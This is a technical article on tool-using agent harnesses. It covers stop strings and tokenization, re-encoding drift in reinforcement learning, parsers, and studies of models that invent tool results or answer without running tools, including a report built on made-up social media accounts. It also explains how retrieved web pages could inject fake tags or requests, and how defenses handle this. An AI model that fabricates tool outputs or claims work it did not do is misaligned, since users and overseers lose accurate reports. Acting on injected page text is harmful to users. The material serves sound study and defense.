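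*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a one-action rule to programming. Its models write programs along with the annotations that a verifier needs to prove that the programs meet their specifications for every possible input. An episode lasts up to 20 turns, and in each turn the model must produce exactly one action. It can run the verifier, execute the program on some input, check that it has not tampered with the specification, or submit its work. In some tasks it can also call a second model to help with the proof. The environment carries out the action and adds the observation to the conversation.

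Text before the action stays in the conversation, but the environment doesn't parse it. A model could therefore invent a verifier report in its reasoning, and its later turns would be based on that report. This could not raise its score, because the environment calculates the score from its own record of what the verifier returned. Ma and colleagues write that "a model gains nothing by claiming that its program verifies". A stop condition alone does not protect the score from such a fabrication.

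The harness also makes some choices about what the observations contain. When a program has very many errors, the harness shows the model only a sample of them. If the verifier takes too long, the harness reports that verification failed, although it might have succeeded with more time. The text still comes from an actual run of the tool, but it does not include everything the tool found.

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a harness for physical robots that also limits the model to exactly one tool call per turn, in this case because the consequences of physical actions are hard to predict. If a robot fails to grasp a cup, it can't go on to carry it, so the agent should see the outcome of each action before choosing the next.

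### Turns without a valid action

Under a one-action rule, the harness must handle turns that contain no usable action or more than one. Search-R1's harness responds by inserting "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." Because this message is in the first person and outside the information tags, it looks like the model's own reasoning. This is the reverse of a fabricated observation, in which the model writes text that looks like tool output. The message does no obvious harm, but it doesn't indicate what went wrong.

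A more specific message can help the model recover. In one of Dariani and colleagues' transcripts, the model mistypes an argument's name in a tool call. The server returns an error that names the unexpected argument, and the model repeats the call with the correct name in its next turn. Two later calls needed the result, so the mistake could have spoiled both. The training examples contained only successful calls, so the model did not learn this correction by imitating them.

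Ma and colleagues discourage invalid turns more strongly. If the environment finds no action in a turn, it adds a short message requesting a valid one, counts the turn against the limit of 20, and subtracts 0.25 from the episode's score. For comparison, an honest but incomplete proof scores between 0 and 1. Without such a penalty, a model in training would have little reason to avoid turns that achieve nothing.

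In *ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark for long sequences of tool calls, the model must write exactly one action line in a structured data format and then wait for the observation. The environment rejects calls that are malformed or have arguments of the wrong type. It also forbids the model to repeat an identical call within an episode, so the model has to reuse the earlier observation. This rule saves work when a tool always gives the same result, but it would suit a live search engine less well because search results can change.

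An evaluation may have good reason to be stricter. *The Default Trap* (2026), a study of how to evaluate agents' plans, ends a run as an error if a response contains several calls, before any of them take effect. It also ends the run, under a separate label, if a response contains no call, and it limits every run to ten responses. These rules make clear what each run measured, but an agent cannot recover from either mistake.

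The harness in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* treats a response with no tool call as the end of the task, and its text as the final report. This avoids a separate answer format, but it makes finishing indistinguishable from forgetting to act. If a robot's model writes "I will now pick up the cup" and makes no call, the task ends before the robot picks up the cup. Search-R1 requires an explicit answer between tags, so a similar mistake would use up one action, and the episode would continue if any actions remained.

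The turn limit matters because, under a rule of one action per turn, every call, correction and answer needs its own turn. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the mid-sized models often wrote correct annotations but ran out of turns before completing the proof. A higher limit would give such models more time, but it would also lengthen episodes in which a model is stuck. NVIDIA's training code lets the developer set the limit, which defaults to 999,999 turns.

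## How the closing tag is recognised, and how recognition fails

Search-R1's demonstration script runs a model whose tokenizer splits `</search>` into several tokens, although the published algorithm assumes the tag is a single token. The first and last of these tokens can also include neighboring text. A stop condition that doesn't allow for this can miss the tag, and the model then keeps generating text after its search request.

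### One tag, several tokens

A tokenizer is software that divides text into tokens and gives each token a number. Developers usually build its vocabulary by starting from single bytes and repeatedly merging pairs that often occur together in a large sample of text. The sample includes many web pages and computer programs, so the vocabulary contains tokens for common combinations of brackets, slashes and line breaks.

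Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026), an article on training models that use tools, shows how these tags are split into tokens for Qwen2.5, the model family behind the demonstration script. Qwen2.5's format puts a tool's result between two "tool_response" tags. The closing tag consists of four tokens: `</` (number 522), `tool` (14172), `_response` (9655) and `>` (29). The opening tag also has four, but its last token is number 397, which combines `>` with a line break because the result starts on a new line. Software that looks for token 29 would therefore miss the `>` in the opening tag.

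The same thing happens to `</search>`. In this table, ␣ is a space, ⏎ is a line break and a dot separates tokens.

| What the model writes | Likely tokens | In the script's stop list |
|---|---|---|
| The tag alone | `</` · `search` · `>` | Yes |
| A space, then the tag | `␣</` · `search` · `>` | Yes |
| The tag, then a line break | `</` · `search` · `>⏎` | Yes |
| The tag, then two line breaks | `</` · `search` · `>⏎⏎` | Yes |
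| A question mark, then the tag | `?</` · `search` · `>` | No |
| The tag, then `<information>` | `</` · `search` · `><` · `information` · `>` | No |

Some of these splits require the vocabulary to have a single token for the combined characters, such as `><`, as vocabularies built from web pages usually do.

The demonstration script deals with the problem by listing six forms of the tag, with or without a space before it and with zero, one or two line breaks after it. It converts each form into a sequence of token IDs. After every new token, it compares the end of the context with all six sequences and halts generation only if one matches exactly.

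The stop list covers blank space around the tag but no other adjacent text. The last row of the table is the most worrying, because a model that goes straight from its request to an invented result could write exactly that. After a search, the script appends `<information>` directly to the model's text and then encodes the whole context again. If the previous turn ended with the bare tag, the context now contains the merged form that the stop list lacks, which gives the model an example to follow.

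A model can also build the tag from unusual tokens. The tokenizer always splits a given string the same way, but a model generates one token at a time and may split the string differently. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), which describes the training software Miles, gives the example of a model that writes "Hello" as "Hel" and "lo" although the vocabulary has a single token for the word. If a model wrote "search" as "sea" and "rch", the tag would look normal but match none of the six sequences.

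If the script misses a closing tag, the model may still end its turn. The script then takes the end-of-turn token to mean that the model has finished, so it prints the request and quits without searching. If the model invents a result and an answer before ending its turn, the script prints those too. The model may also invent a result, reason about it and write a second request whose tag does match. The script then runs only the second query, and the invented result stays in the context as the reply to the first. None of these outcomes produces an error message.

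The six forms probably reflect what the trained model usually writes, so a miss may be rare with this model. Someone who reuses the script with another model or another tag would need a new list.

### Searching the decoded text

A detector can instead convert the tokens back into text and look for the tag there. This works however the tag is split into tokens, but the detector still has to handle any extra characters in the last token.

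*BUG*, MaxBourdon's report on the agent library smolagents, describes a detector that missed a stop string. The library's default stop strings were "Observation:" and "Calling tools:". Its code added the text of each new token to a running string and checked whether that string ended with a stop string. The model, a version of Qwen2.5 for programming, wrote the final colon and a line break as one token, so the running string ended in a line break and the check failed.

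In the example, a user asks the agent to join "foo" and "bar", and then to do it again. The first reply is clean, but by the second request the context contains the library's record of the earlier step. The agent then follows its code with "Calling tools:" and an imitation of that record, which only the harness should write. MaxBourdon proposed keeping the last few characters of the old text and searching for the stop string anywhere in those characters plus the new token. After this change, the agent's steps took noticeably less time and its work improved somewhat, though the report gives no figures.

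Transformers, a widely used library for running models, has a more careful method called StopStringCriteria. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* explains it with the stop string "stop". The sequence "st", "opera" triggers it, and so does "las", "topper", because the decoded text contains "stop" in both cases. The method works backward from the last token. Suppose the model has written `␣</`, `search` and `>⏎`:

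1. The last token begins with `>`, the final character of `</search>`. The remaining part to match is `</search`.
2. The token before it, `search`, matches the end of that part and leaves `</`.
3. The token before that ends in `</`, which completes the match. Its extra space doesn't matter.

A single stop string therefore replaces the script's six and also covers the question mark and `<information>` cases. To save time, the method precomputes where each vocabulary item could fit into the stop string. It also requires the match to overlap the last token, so a sample tag in the prompt can't halt generation. The check runs after every token, so it should still catch each new tag as the model completes it.

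The method can miss a stop string containing a character that takes up more than one token. With Qwen2.5's tokenizer, the Korean word 끝 ("end") is one token at the start of a phrase, but after the word for "conversation" it breaks into three fragments, none of which is a readable character on its own. Transformers decodes each vocabulary item separately when it prepares its tables, so it can't put the character back together, and generation continues past the stop string. Tags in plain English letters avoid this problem.

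vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, decodes the tokens as a running sequence, which should handle such fragments better. After each update it searches only the part of the text where a new match could be. If the new text has $k$ characters and the stop string has $L$, the search covers the last

$$k + L - 1$$

characters. `</search>` has nine characters, and `>⏎` adds two, so vLLM searches the last ten. Those ten characters are the tag and the line break, and it finds the tag.

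Other settings can cause the closing tag to be missed. vLLM lets a developer set a minimum number of tokens for each reply. It doesn't look for stop strings until the reply is longer than that, and it never goes back to check the earlier text. With a minimum of 50 tokens, it misses the closing tag of a search request that the model completes after 30. The model can then go on to fabricate the search results, which a developer who set the minimum to discourage very short answers probably wouldn't expect.

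### Dedicated tokens

Token boundaries cause no trouble if the closing tag is a single token that never merges with neighboring text. Qwen2.5 has such tokens for the start and end of a tool call, with IDs 151657 and 151658. The software then only has to compare each new token's ID with that of the closing tag. vLLM recognizes the end-of-sequence token this way, and developers can specify the IDs of additional stop tokens. This check works even when the conversion of tokens to text is turned off, a setting in which vLLM does not accept stop strings.

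Stopping on a dedicated token works only if the model writes that token. A model that knows the format only from its prompt will probably spell the tag with ordinary tokens, and so may a trained model that copies the tag from documentation. The characters look the same, but the token IDs are different, so the stop doesn't trigger. A stop string would catch the spelled-out tag but might miss the dedicated token, because vLLM leaves special tokens out of the decoded text by default. A harness should set both kinds of stop to catch both versions.

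Some models use one token to end their turn and begin the next message. According to LMSYS, GLM-4.7 ends a turn by writing either the marker that opens a user's message or the marker that opens an observation. This resembles ReAct's practice of stopping at the observation label. The model can write the wrong marker, for instance if it opens an observation but the harness needs to insert an error message in the user's role. Miles then replaces the marker with the correct one and leaves that position out of training.

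| Method | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token sequences | The last few token numbers with a fixed list | Misses any split that is not on the list |
| End of the decoded text | The final characters with the stop string | Misses the tag if the last token has extra characters |
| Search of the decoded text | All places where a new match could be | May miss characters split across tokens, or special tokens that decoding leaves out |
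| Dedicated token | The last token number with one other number | Misses the marker if the model spells it with ordinary tokens |

### Llama 3 and the word "Observation"

The cause of a missed stop can be hard to identify. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* reports that the Llama 3 models, unlike Mixtral, ran past "Observation", and gives tokenization only as a suspected cause. As a workaround, the semiconductor agent has a second version of the format with the label "Response", and its harness chooses stop strings according to the model.

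One possible explanation is the line break before "Observation" in LangChain's stop string. Llama 3's vocabulary has many tokens that join punctuation to a line break, while Mixtral's normally keeps the line break separate, so a detector that compared token numbers could work with one model and fail with the other. But changing the word would not fix that unless the new stop string also left out the line break. Llama 3 might instead have split "Observation" in an unexpected way. Neither problem would have affected a search of the decoded text, so the workaround suggests that some part of the system was comparing tokens, or that the models were writing the label differently from the stop string. Printing the token numbers around the label would have shown which explanation was right.

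### Whether the tag stays in the text

Inference programs differ in whether they include the stop string in the output. Hugging Face's Transformers library keeps it. In Hugging Face's example, a list of large US states generated with the stop string "Texas" ends with "Texas". vLLM removes the stop string by default but has a setting to keep it.

If the program removes the tag, the harness in the hockey example receives this:

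```
<search> players represented by agent Mike Barnett
```

When the closing tag is missing, a parser that looks for both tags will find no request. If the harness adds the text to the context unchanged, the search results will also appear inside the unclosed request. The harness therefore has to put the closing tag back.

vLLM's setting for keeping stop strings in the output applies to every stop string in a call, so a harness that also stops at `<information>` would have to remove that tag itself. It is simpler to let vLLM remove whichever stop string it finds. vLLM also reports which string ended the turn, so the harness can add `</search>` back only when that tag was the reason.

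Removing the closing tag matters when users see text as the model writes it. If `</search>` is the longest stop string, vLLM holds back the latest eight characters until the turn ends, because users might otherwise see most of the tag before vLLM recognized it.

### Cutting inside a token and encoding it again

When the model generates `>⏎` as one token, the closing tag ends partway through that token. vLLM can cut the text after the bracket, but it leaves the list of token IDs unchanged, so the text ends in `>` while the list ends in 397, the ID for `>⏎`. If the harness saves only the text and encodes it again later, it gets 29 instead of the 397 that the model generated.

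For someone who only wants an answer about ice hockey, this rarely matters. In reinforcement learning, it can spoil the training. The trainer has the model produce rollouts, scores them, and changes the weights so that the tokens in good rollouts become more likely. In a simple form, the direction of the change is

$$A \sum_t \nabla \log p_M(y_t \mid c_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is a token in the rollout, $c_t$ is the context before it, and $A$ is positive if the rollout did better than expected. The formula assumes that the model itself chose $y_t$ after seeing $c_t$.

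Suppose the model gives `>⏎` a probability of 90% at the end of a request and `>` a probability of 2%. It writes `>⏎`, the search succeeds and the answer is right. After re-encoding, the trainer rewards `>`, which the model didn't write. The formula raises the rewarded token's raw score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so `>` gets a push of 0.98, almost ten times the 0.10 that `>⏎` should have received. These probabilities are invented, but the mechanism applies generally.

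The mistake also changes the context for every later token. LMSYS warns that probabilities can differ greatly between two slightly different contexts, which can make training unstable. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* adds that the usual correction, which reweights tokens one by one, cannot fix this because the two sequences may not have the same tokens.

Cutting at a tag is only one source of such changes. Many harnesses convert a tool call into structured data and then back into text, which can add spaces after commas and colons. Some parsers also repair malformed calls. As the vLLM project points out, this hides the model's mistake from the trainer, so the model doesn't learn to avoid it.

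The remedy in Hugging Face's article is never to re-encode decoded tokens. The harness keeps the original token numbers in a list. It decodes a copy to read the search query, encodes only the new tool result, and appends the result's token numbers to the list. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return token numbers along with the text, so agents that use it over a standard web interface can do this too.

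If the model wrote `>⏎` as a single token (397), a harness that keeps the original token IDs can't end the context right after the bracket. It can keep the line break and start the result after it, which has no drawback. Or it can replace 397 with 29, the token for `>` alone, and exclude that position from training, as Miles does when it corrects GLM-4.7's markers.

Keeping the numbers also saves computation. LMSYS requires each turn's prompt to begin with exactly the tokens of the previous turn, both prompt and output, so the trainer can process a whole episode as one sequence. For programming tasks with 30 to 50 turns, this takes roughly a tenth of the computation needed to process every turn separately.

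The two articles differ on how much model-specific code is needed. Hugging Face argues that one short procedure is enough for almost all models. The procedure works if adding a tool result leaves the earlier part of the formatted conversation unchanged, which was true for 18 of the 19 model families it tested. The exception, Qwen3, needed a change to one line of its formatting template. LMSYS's software, Miles, checks the same property but adds small corrections for individual models. For example, Qwen3 stops at its end-of-turn token, but its format puts a line break after that token, so Miles adds one.

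Hugging Face's own example seems to need the same correction. Its Qwen2.5 format also has a line break after the end-of-turn token, but the text that the procedure appends starts with the next message's opening marker, so the line break is lost. Training remains consistent, because the model generated its later turns with the same line break missing from the context. But the model trains on a format that differs slightly from the one a normal chat program would give it.

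### Stopping during generation and cutting afterwards

Some interfaces do not support stop strings, or limit how many a developer can set. The harness can then let the model finish and cut the text at the first closing tag. Because a model writes from left to right, the tokens after the tag can't affect the ones before it. If $s$ is the text up to and including the first closing tag and $r$ is whatever would follow, then

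$$P(s) = \sum_{r} P(s, r)$$

Cutting produces the same requests, with the same probabilities, as stopping on time.

Letting the model write past the closing tag and deleting the extra text afterwards costs more than stopping at the tag. If a request takes 30 tokens and the model goes on for another 300, the operator pays for eleven times as many tokens as the harness uses. Users who watch the text appear may also read an invented result before the harness deletes it. The harness must delete the extra text before doing anything else with the turn, whereas a stop condition prevents the model from generating it.

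In April 2026, MiroFish, a program whose agent writes reports from a database of linked facts, had a bug because its harness left this step out. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a tool call and then a made-up result block in the same turn. The harness found the call and ran the real tool, but it added the model's entire turn to the history, followed by the real result. On its next turn, the model saw two results for one call, with the made-up one first.

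In one test report, the first section cited social media accounts with quotations and engagement figures, including one post with 312 likes. None of the accounts existed in the data. The model had made them up in its first turn and used them throughout the section, even though the real tool was run. A real result can correct an invented one if the two clearly conflict, but invented usernames and quotations may look like additional findings.

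The proposed fix was to delete every complete result block from the model's turn before saving it, and to tell the model in the prompt not to write such blocks. Deleting the blocks helps, but it misses any block without a closing tag and keeps any text after a block, such as a sentence that repeats the invented figures. Cutting the turn at the end of the call would remove all of this, however the model had formatted the invented result.

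### A parser that searches the whole context

After generation stops, the harness has to extract the query. Search-R1's demonstration script uses a pattern to find every piece of text between `<search>` and `</search>` in the whole context, including the prompt and all the retrieved passages, and takes the last one.

This works when the turn has just ended with a request, because the last match is then normally the new query. It fails when the turn ends for another reason, such as reaching the script's limit of 1,024 new tokens per turn. If the model uses all of them on reasoning without making a request, the output contains neither a stop sequence nor an end-of-turn token. The script treats every such turn as a search, so it retrieves an old query.

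In the hockey example, the model might search for Barnett's clients, read the passages, and then reason until it runs out of tokens. The script would repeat the search and insert the same passages again, possibly in the middle of a sentence. The results would be real, but the model had not issued a search request at that point. If the model ran out of tokens on the first turn, the last match would be the sample request in the prompt, whose text is just "query". The script would look up "query" in Wikipedia and present three passages about it as relevant to a question about ice hockey.

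The script has a branch that inserts an empty result for turns without a query. But the prompt always contains the sample request, so the parser always finds a match. The branch can run only if the latest match is completely empty, as in `<search></search>`.

An unclosed opening tag can add unwanted text to a later query. If the model writes "I could use `<search>` for this" in its reasoning and later makes a proper request, the pattern matches from the earlier tag, so the query also includes the text between the two opening tags.

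Unlike the published algorithm, the script does not stop at `</answer>` or limit the number of actions. It relies on the model to end its turn after answering. If the model keeps writing until it reaches the token limit, the script runs an old query even though the model has already answered. Without an action limit, a model that keeps running out of tokens could make the script repeat the same search indefinitely.

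The main fix is for the script to search only the model's new text and treat a turn without a complete request as an invalid action. This is a small change because the script already decodes that text into a separate variable before it calls the parser. If the model writes an unclosed tag before its real request, the parser can start from the last opening tag before the closing one.

### Tags in queries and retrieved pages

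A harness may also meet its own tags as ordinary content. Suppose a user asks what the closing search tag does in Search-R1, and the model writes:

```
<search> meaning of </search> in Search-R1 </search>
```

Generation stops at the first closing tag, and the search engine receives only "meaning of". If a final answer quotes a page that contains `</answer>`, the answer the user gets breaks off there. The stop condition works as intended in both cases, but it doesn't distinguish a tag that ends an action from one the model is quoting.

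Retrieved text raises a more serious problem, because a stranger may have written it. If a web page contains `</information>`, the result block appears to end early, and the model may read the rest of the page as its own reasoning or as part of its instructions. The tag could be there by accident, as in a tutorial on Search-R1, or someone could have added it to mislead the model. Every result block still comes from the harness, but the model can no longer tell where the block ends.

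The script's parser can also run a search request that came from a web page. If a retrieved page contains a complete request and the model's next turn runs out of tokens, the page's query may be the last one in the context, and the script will run it. The harm is probably small with a search engine, but with a tool that can send messages or delete files, a web page could cause an action that the model never requested. Searching only the model's new text prevents this, although the model might still copy a request from the page into its own turn, and the parser would then treat it as genuine.

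The harness can protect the boundary by altering tags in outside text before inserting it. It can replace `<` with `&lt;`, the HTML code for an angle bracket, at least in the harness's own tags. The model can usually still understand the text, though this is inconvenient if the text contains code that the model has to copy exactly. Deleting the tags is riskier because the text on either side can join to form a new tag, so the filter has to run repeatedly until it finds nothing more to remove. Exact matching also misses near copies, such as a tag with an extra space, which the parser won't recognise but a model may well read as the end of the block.

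A stronger defense uses reserved tokens for the boundaries and prevents outside text from producing them. Reserving the tokens isn't enough, because many tokenizers convert the characters that spell a special token into the token itself, so a web page could contain a working marker by spelling it out. The harness has to encode outside text with that conversion switched off, then add the real boundary tokens by their ID numbers. Hugging Face's procedure keeps the model's own tokens intact, but it formats and encodes the tool result together with its markers, so it would need this precaution.

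*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) combines reserved tokens with a filter and special training. The filter removes the reserved markers from outside text. The training includes examples with instructions hidden in that text, and teaches the model to follow only the instructions in the developer's part of the prompt. A later method from the same group, *SecAlign*, trains the model to prefer a reply that ignores a hidden instruction over one that obeys it. The training is necessary because a page can influence a model without any tags if it contains a request in an ordinary sentence. Even a perfectly marked boundary only helps if the model treats the text inside it as information instead of instructions.

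## What happens when a call and an answer share one generation

If nothing stops a model after a tool call, it may write its final answer in the same turn. The harness must then act on either the call or the answer, and if it accepts the answer, the tool never runs. In *Auditing Automated Evaluation, Error Propagation, and Runtime Mitigation in Tool-Using Language Agents*, Gurram (2026) tested thirteen models in a harness that works this way. Gurram later re-analyzed the results, withdrew several claims and retitled the study *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*.

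### A parser that looks for the answer first

Gurram classes nine of the models as proprietary, all from OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek. The other four are open-weight models, which anyone can download. The tasks involve calendars, weather, medical records and general knowledge, and typically need one to three tool calls. The tools are simulated by short programs that always give the same response to the same request, so Gurram could work out afterwards what each tool should have returned.

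The harness uses a ReAct-style prompt and sets no stop string. After each turn, its parser gives a final answer priority over an action. A turn might look like this, with a final answer based on an example in the paper:

```
Thought: I need the current weather in London.
Action: get_weather
Action Input: {"city": "London"}
Final Answer: I retrieved London's weather: sunny, 18°C.
```

When one generation contains both a complete tool call and a final answer, a harness could run the call and get the tool's real output. Gurram's harness instead returns the final answer and ends the episode without running the call. Its log then shows no tool call, even though the model wrote one.

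In the main set of 1,350 episodes with the proprietary models, 469 ended without any tool running. In 462 of these apparent failures to use a tool (more than 98%), the model had called a tool but had also written a final answer in the same turn, and the harness did not run the call.

Not all of these episodes contained a fabrication. Gurram counts one only if the final answer reports a tool result that no tool returned. A model can instead answer from memory or leave the result open. In the figures from the study's earlier version, 179 of the 469 episodes (38%) contained a fabrication by this definition.

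### Differences between models

The earlier version gives these figures for the proprietary models:

| Model | Episodes | Share in which a tool ran | Share with an unsupported result claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 200 | 99% | 0.5% |
| o3-mini | 50 | 88% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 86% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 200 | 85% | 12% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50 | 76% | 16% |
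| GPT-3.5-turbo | 200 | 59.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 200 | 40% | 12% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 200 | 5% | 37.5% |

In the revised study, the rates of unsupported claims range from 0% to 42.5% and have a correlation of 0.88 with the rates of missing calls. Part of this correlation follows from the definition, because a claim counts as unsupported only if no tool ran, so a model that always calls its tools scores zero. Gemini-2.0-Flash also has a large influence on the correlation, which falls from about 0.90 in the table to about 0.71 without that model.

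A missing call did not always lead to a false claim. GPT-4.1-mini made 24 false claims in 30 episodes without a call, while GPT-4o-mini made 24 in 120.

Larger models did not consistently call tools more often. GPT-4.1-nano called them more often than GPT-4.1-mini, and Qwen2.5-7B called a tool in 99.5% of episodes, compared with 61% for Qwen2.5-14B. GPT-4o always called a tool, even with no stop string, but with only 50 episodes, its true rate of false claims could still be as high as about 6%.

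Gurram used an automatic classifier to find the claims. For the earlier version, a manual check confirmed 37 of 40 flagged episodes, a precision of 92.5%. With so few cases, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 97%, and Gurram withdraws the figure in the revised study. Recall, the share of real fabrications that the classifier finds, is harder to measure because someone also has to read the answers it did not flag. Gurram treats recall as provisional in the revised study until people have labeled more answers.

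Errors in precision and recall push the estimate in opposite directions:

$$\text{true rate} = \text{flagged rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

If precision were 92.5% and recall a hypothetical 80%, the 37.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash would become about 43%. Errors of this size could easily reorder the models in the middle of the table, but they are too small to explain the gap between GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini-2.0-Flash.

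### How fabrication distorts benchmark scores

Benchmarks often score an agent by comparing its answer with a reference text. The text-matching rule that Gurram tested accepts an answer if the first 20 characters of the reference appear near the start of the answer, or if the two texts share any content word of more than three letters. Almost any answer about the weather in London will contain "London" or "weather", so the rule accepts an invented temperature as easily as a real one.

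Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% under text matching but 5.6% under a validator, a program that checks the answer against what the tools should have returned. The lower score is close to the share of episodes in which the model ran any tool.

Using language models as judges helped but did not solve the problem. In the earlier version, three models voted on whether each answer matched the reference, and they accepted 66 of Gemini-2.0-Flash's 200 answers. A tool had run in only 10 of the 200 episodes, so at least 56 of the accepted answers were produced without a tool result. Some may have been right by luck or from memory, but the judges saw only the answer and the reference, so they could not check where the answer came from.

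Fabrication can also make a model look robust. Gurram's main set of episodes tested how agents cope with errors by changing one argument in the first tool call, such as replacing London with Manchester. The change can take effect only if the harness runs a call. Gemini-2.0-Flash appeared to reject 95% of the corrupted calls because it had almost no calls to corrupt. In the ten episodes where the change took effect, the judges marked nine answers wrong, the highest rate among the thirteen models. Ten episodes are too few to rank the models reliably, but they don't support calling Gemini-2.0-Flash robust.

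The measured effect of the corrupted arguments also depended on the scoring method. Under the validator, the error rate on the same tasks was 22.0 percentage points higher with a corrupted argument than without one, and 44.7 points higher when the corrupted call ran without an error message. Judges working from reference texts detected only about a fifth to a ninth of the effect, and text matching showed the opposite effect.

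*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts errors into tool results, such as a report that an airline booking has changed when it has not. A run counts as triggered only once the agent has received the false information, so an agent that never calls the tool is left out of the comparison instead of being mistaken for a robust one. The benchmark does not accept the agent's own statements as evidence against the error, so an invented observation that happened to contradict the false report would not count as checking.

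Their results also show why the order of events matters. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the error and also saw real evidence against it. That evidence arrived before the agent first used the affected information in 17 of these runs and afterwards in 27. A score based only on the final outcome would treat the two groups alike. In Gurram's harness, an answer in the same turn as the first request always comes before any evidence from the tool.

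Checking the final state of a database instead of the answer's wording has a similar weakness. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 496 tasks from four tool-calling benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92. In one task, a user asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without calling the return tool. The agent passed because the benchmark expected the database to stay unchanged and its rubric did not explicitly require the return. A model that invented two successful returns would have left the database in the same state.

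Most of the 92 disagreements probably had other causes, such as wrong reference answers and overly strict matching. But the remedy that Vaghasiya and colleagues propose would also catch many fabrications. Their benchmark, Tool-Veritas, first checks that the required changes happened. A language model then judges only qualities such as how clearly the agent communicated, and it cannot overrule a failed check. Across 420 results from six models, the benchmark never passed a run that the experts considered a failure, though it failed 19 that they considered successful.

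Gurram also tested a monitor that runs alongside the agent. It counts tool errors, looks for words such as "invalid" in the reasoning, and checks whether the tool results support the numbers in the answer. If it finds a problem, the agent declines to answer. The monitor cannot detect a fabrication made without a tool call, because there is no observation to compare with the answer. In the earlier version, Gurram reported that the monitor reduced wrong answers for every model that called tools, but he withdrew this claim in the revised study because the reduction mainly reflected how often the monitor made the agent decline. For a task that always needs a tool, a harness could simply reject any answer given before a tool has run.

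### What the stop would have changed

Gurram suggests three remedies: a stop sequence after the action, a rule rejecting answers that follow an unexecuted action, and native function calling, in which the model requests tools through a dedicated interface. The study did not test the first two, so it does not directly measure the stop sequence's effect.

The existing episodes support a fairly firm prediction of what stopping at the end of the action would do. In the 462 episodes with both an action and an answer, the turn would have ended before the answer, so the harness would have received only the action. The number of episodes without a call would fall from 469 to about 7, and the share with a call would rise from 65% to more than 99%. This assumes that the action came first, that the software recognized where it ended, and that the harness could parse it.

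What would happen next is harder to predict. The harness did not tell the models which arguments each tool expected, so some of the extra calls would probably have failed. When Gurram added this information to the prompt for GPT-4o-mini, the model's accuracy on tasks without corrupted arguments rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. A model can also make up a value after a tool has run and failed, and stopping at the closing tag does not prevent that. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studies this problem.

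The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the missing stop from that of the parser's preference for answers. The table shows what would happen to a turn with a request followed by an answer.

| | Parser gives the answer priority | Parser gives the action priority |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | Returns the answer, and the tool never runs | Runs the tool, but the invented text stays in the context unless the harness deletes it |
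| Stop at the end of the action | Runs the tool, because no answer exists yet | Runs the tool, because no answer exists yet |

Gurram's harness is in the top left cell. Changing either the stop or the parser would have made the harness run the tool. Changing only the parser would have risked the problem in MiroFish, where the model saw its own invented result next to the real one.

Where generation stops also matters. A stop at the observation label, LangChain's default, would cut off only turns that contain an invented observation, not those that go straight from the action to the answer. The count of 462 does not separate the two kinds, so in this harness that stop could cut off anywhere from almost none of the turns to almost all of them.

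### Evidence from other harnesses

In Gurram's one comparison with a different interface, Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of episodes with the ReAct prompt and in 93.5% with native function calling. Unsupported claims, as Gurram defines them, could therefore have occurred in at most 6.5% of episodes with the new interface. The result shows that the harness matters a great deal, but not how much of the improvement a stop alone would bring, because the switch changed the format of the request and how the harness reads it, as well as how a turn ends.

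A prompt can also forbid the model from putting a call and an answer in the same response. *DeReAct* (2026), a study of agents that divide their work among several components, instructs the model to write exactly one thought and one action per response, and never to combine an action with a final answer. But the same prompt lists "Execute the action and observe the result" among the model's steps, which could encourage it to write the observation itself. The study uses this prompt in every configuration it compares, so its results do not show whether the rule works.

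The weather example from Hugging Face's course is the closest thing to a direct test. Adding the stop string removed the invented report. The run with the stop string was also capped at 150 tokens instead of 200, but this can't explain the result, because even the output with the invented report is well under 150 tokens. The example is only one question to one model, so it doesn't show how often the stop string makes a difference.

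The semiconductor team's experience with Llama 3 supports the same conclusion. The team had to override LangChain's standard function for creating agents in order to choose stop strings for each model. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* describes this as necessary for stable operation, but gives no failure counts from before and after the change.

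There appears to be no larger published experiment that varies only whether generation stops at the closing tag. Such an experiment would cost little to run. It would need the same tasks, models, prompt and parser in both conditions, and it should count invented observations separately from answers that skip the observation. It should also score the final answers against what the tools returned, because waiting for a tool's result helps only if the model then uses it properly.

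It would also need newer models. All thirteen in Gurram's study date from 2025 or earlier, and current models could have quite different rates. The simulated tools are another limitation. Gurram ran a pilot with real tools, which grew from 37 tasks in an earlier version to 320 cases in the revised study. But the pilot uses different tasks and only OpenAI models, so it doesn't establish whether Gemini-2.0-Flash, the model with the fewest calls, would behave the same way with real tools.

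GPT-4o-mini, an older model, ran a tool only 40% of the time in Gurram's episodes. In Tool-Veritas, which uses a different harness, it made all the required changes in 58 of 70 tasks (83%). The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and Tool-Veritas lets a model correct a failed call, but GPT-4o-mini can clearly use tools far more often than it did in Gurram's harness.

Among the newer models in Tool-Veritas, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made all the required changes in 66 of 70 tasks, so at most four of its runs could have ended with a false claim of completion. This is encouraging, but it reflects the whole harness and does not show what the model would write after a tool call if nothing stopped it.

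## Training models to stop, and training them to simulate tools

If nothing stops a model after a tool call, what it writes next depends largely on its training. In reinforcement learning on tool use, each rollout mixes the model's tokens with text from the tool, and the developer has to decide which to train on. Most search agents learn only from the tokens they wrote. Some methods instead teach a model to predict a tool's replies, or even to write them.

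### Leaving observations out of the loss

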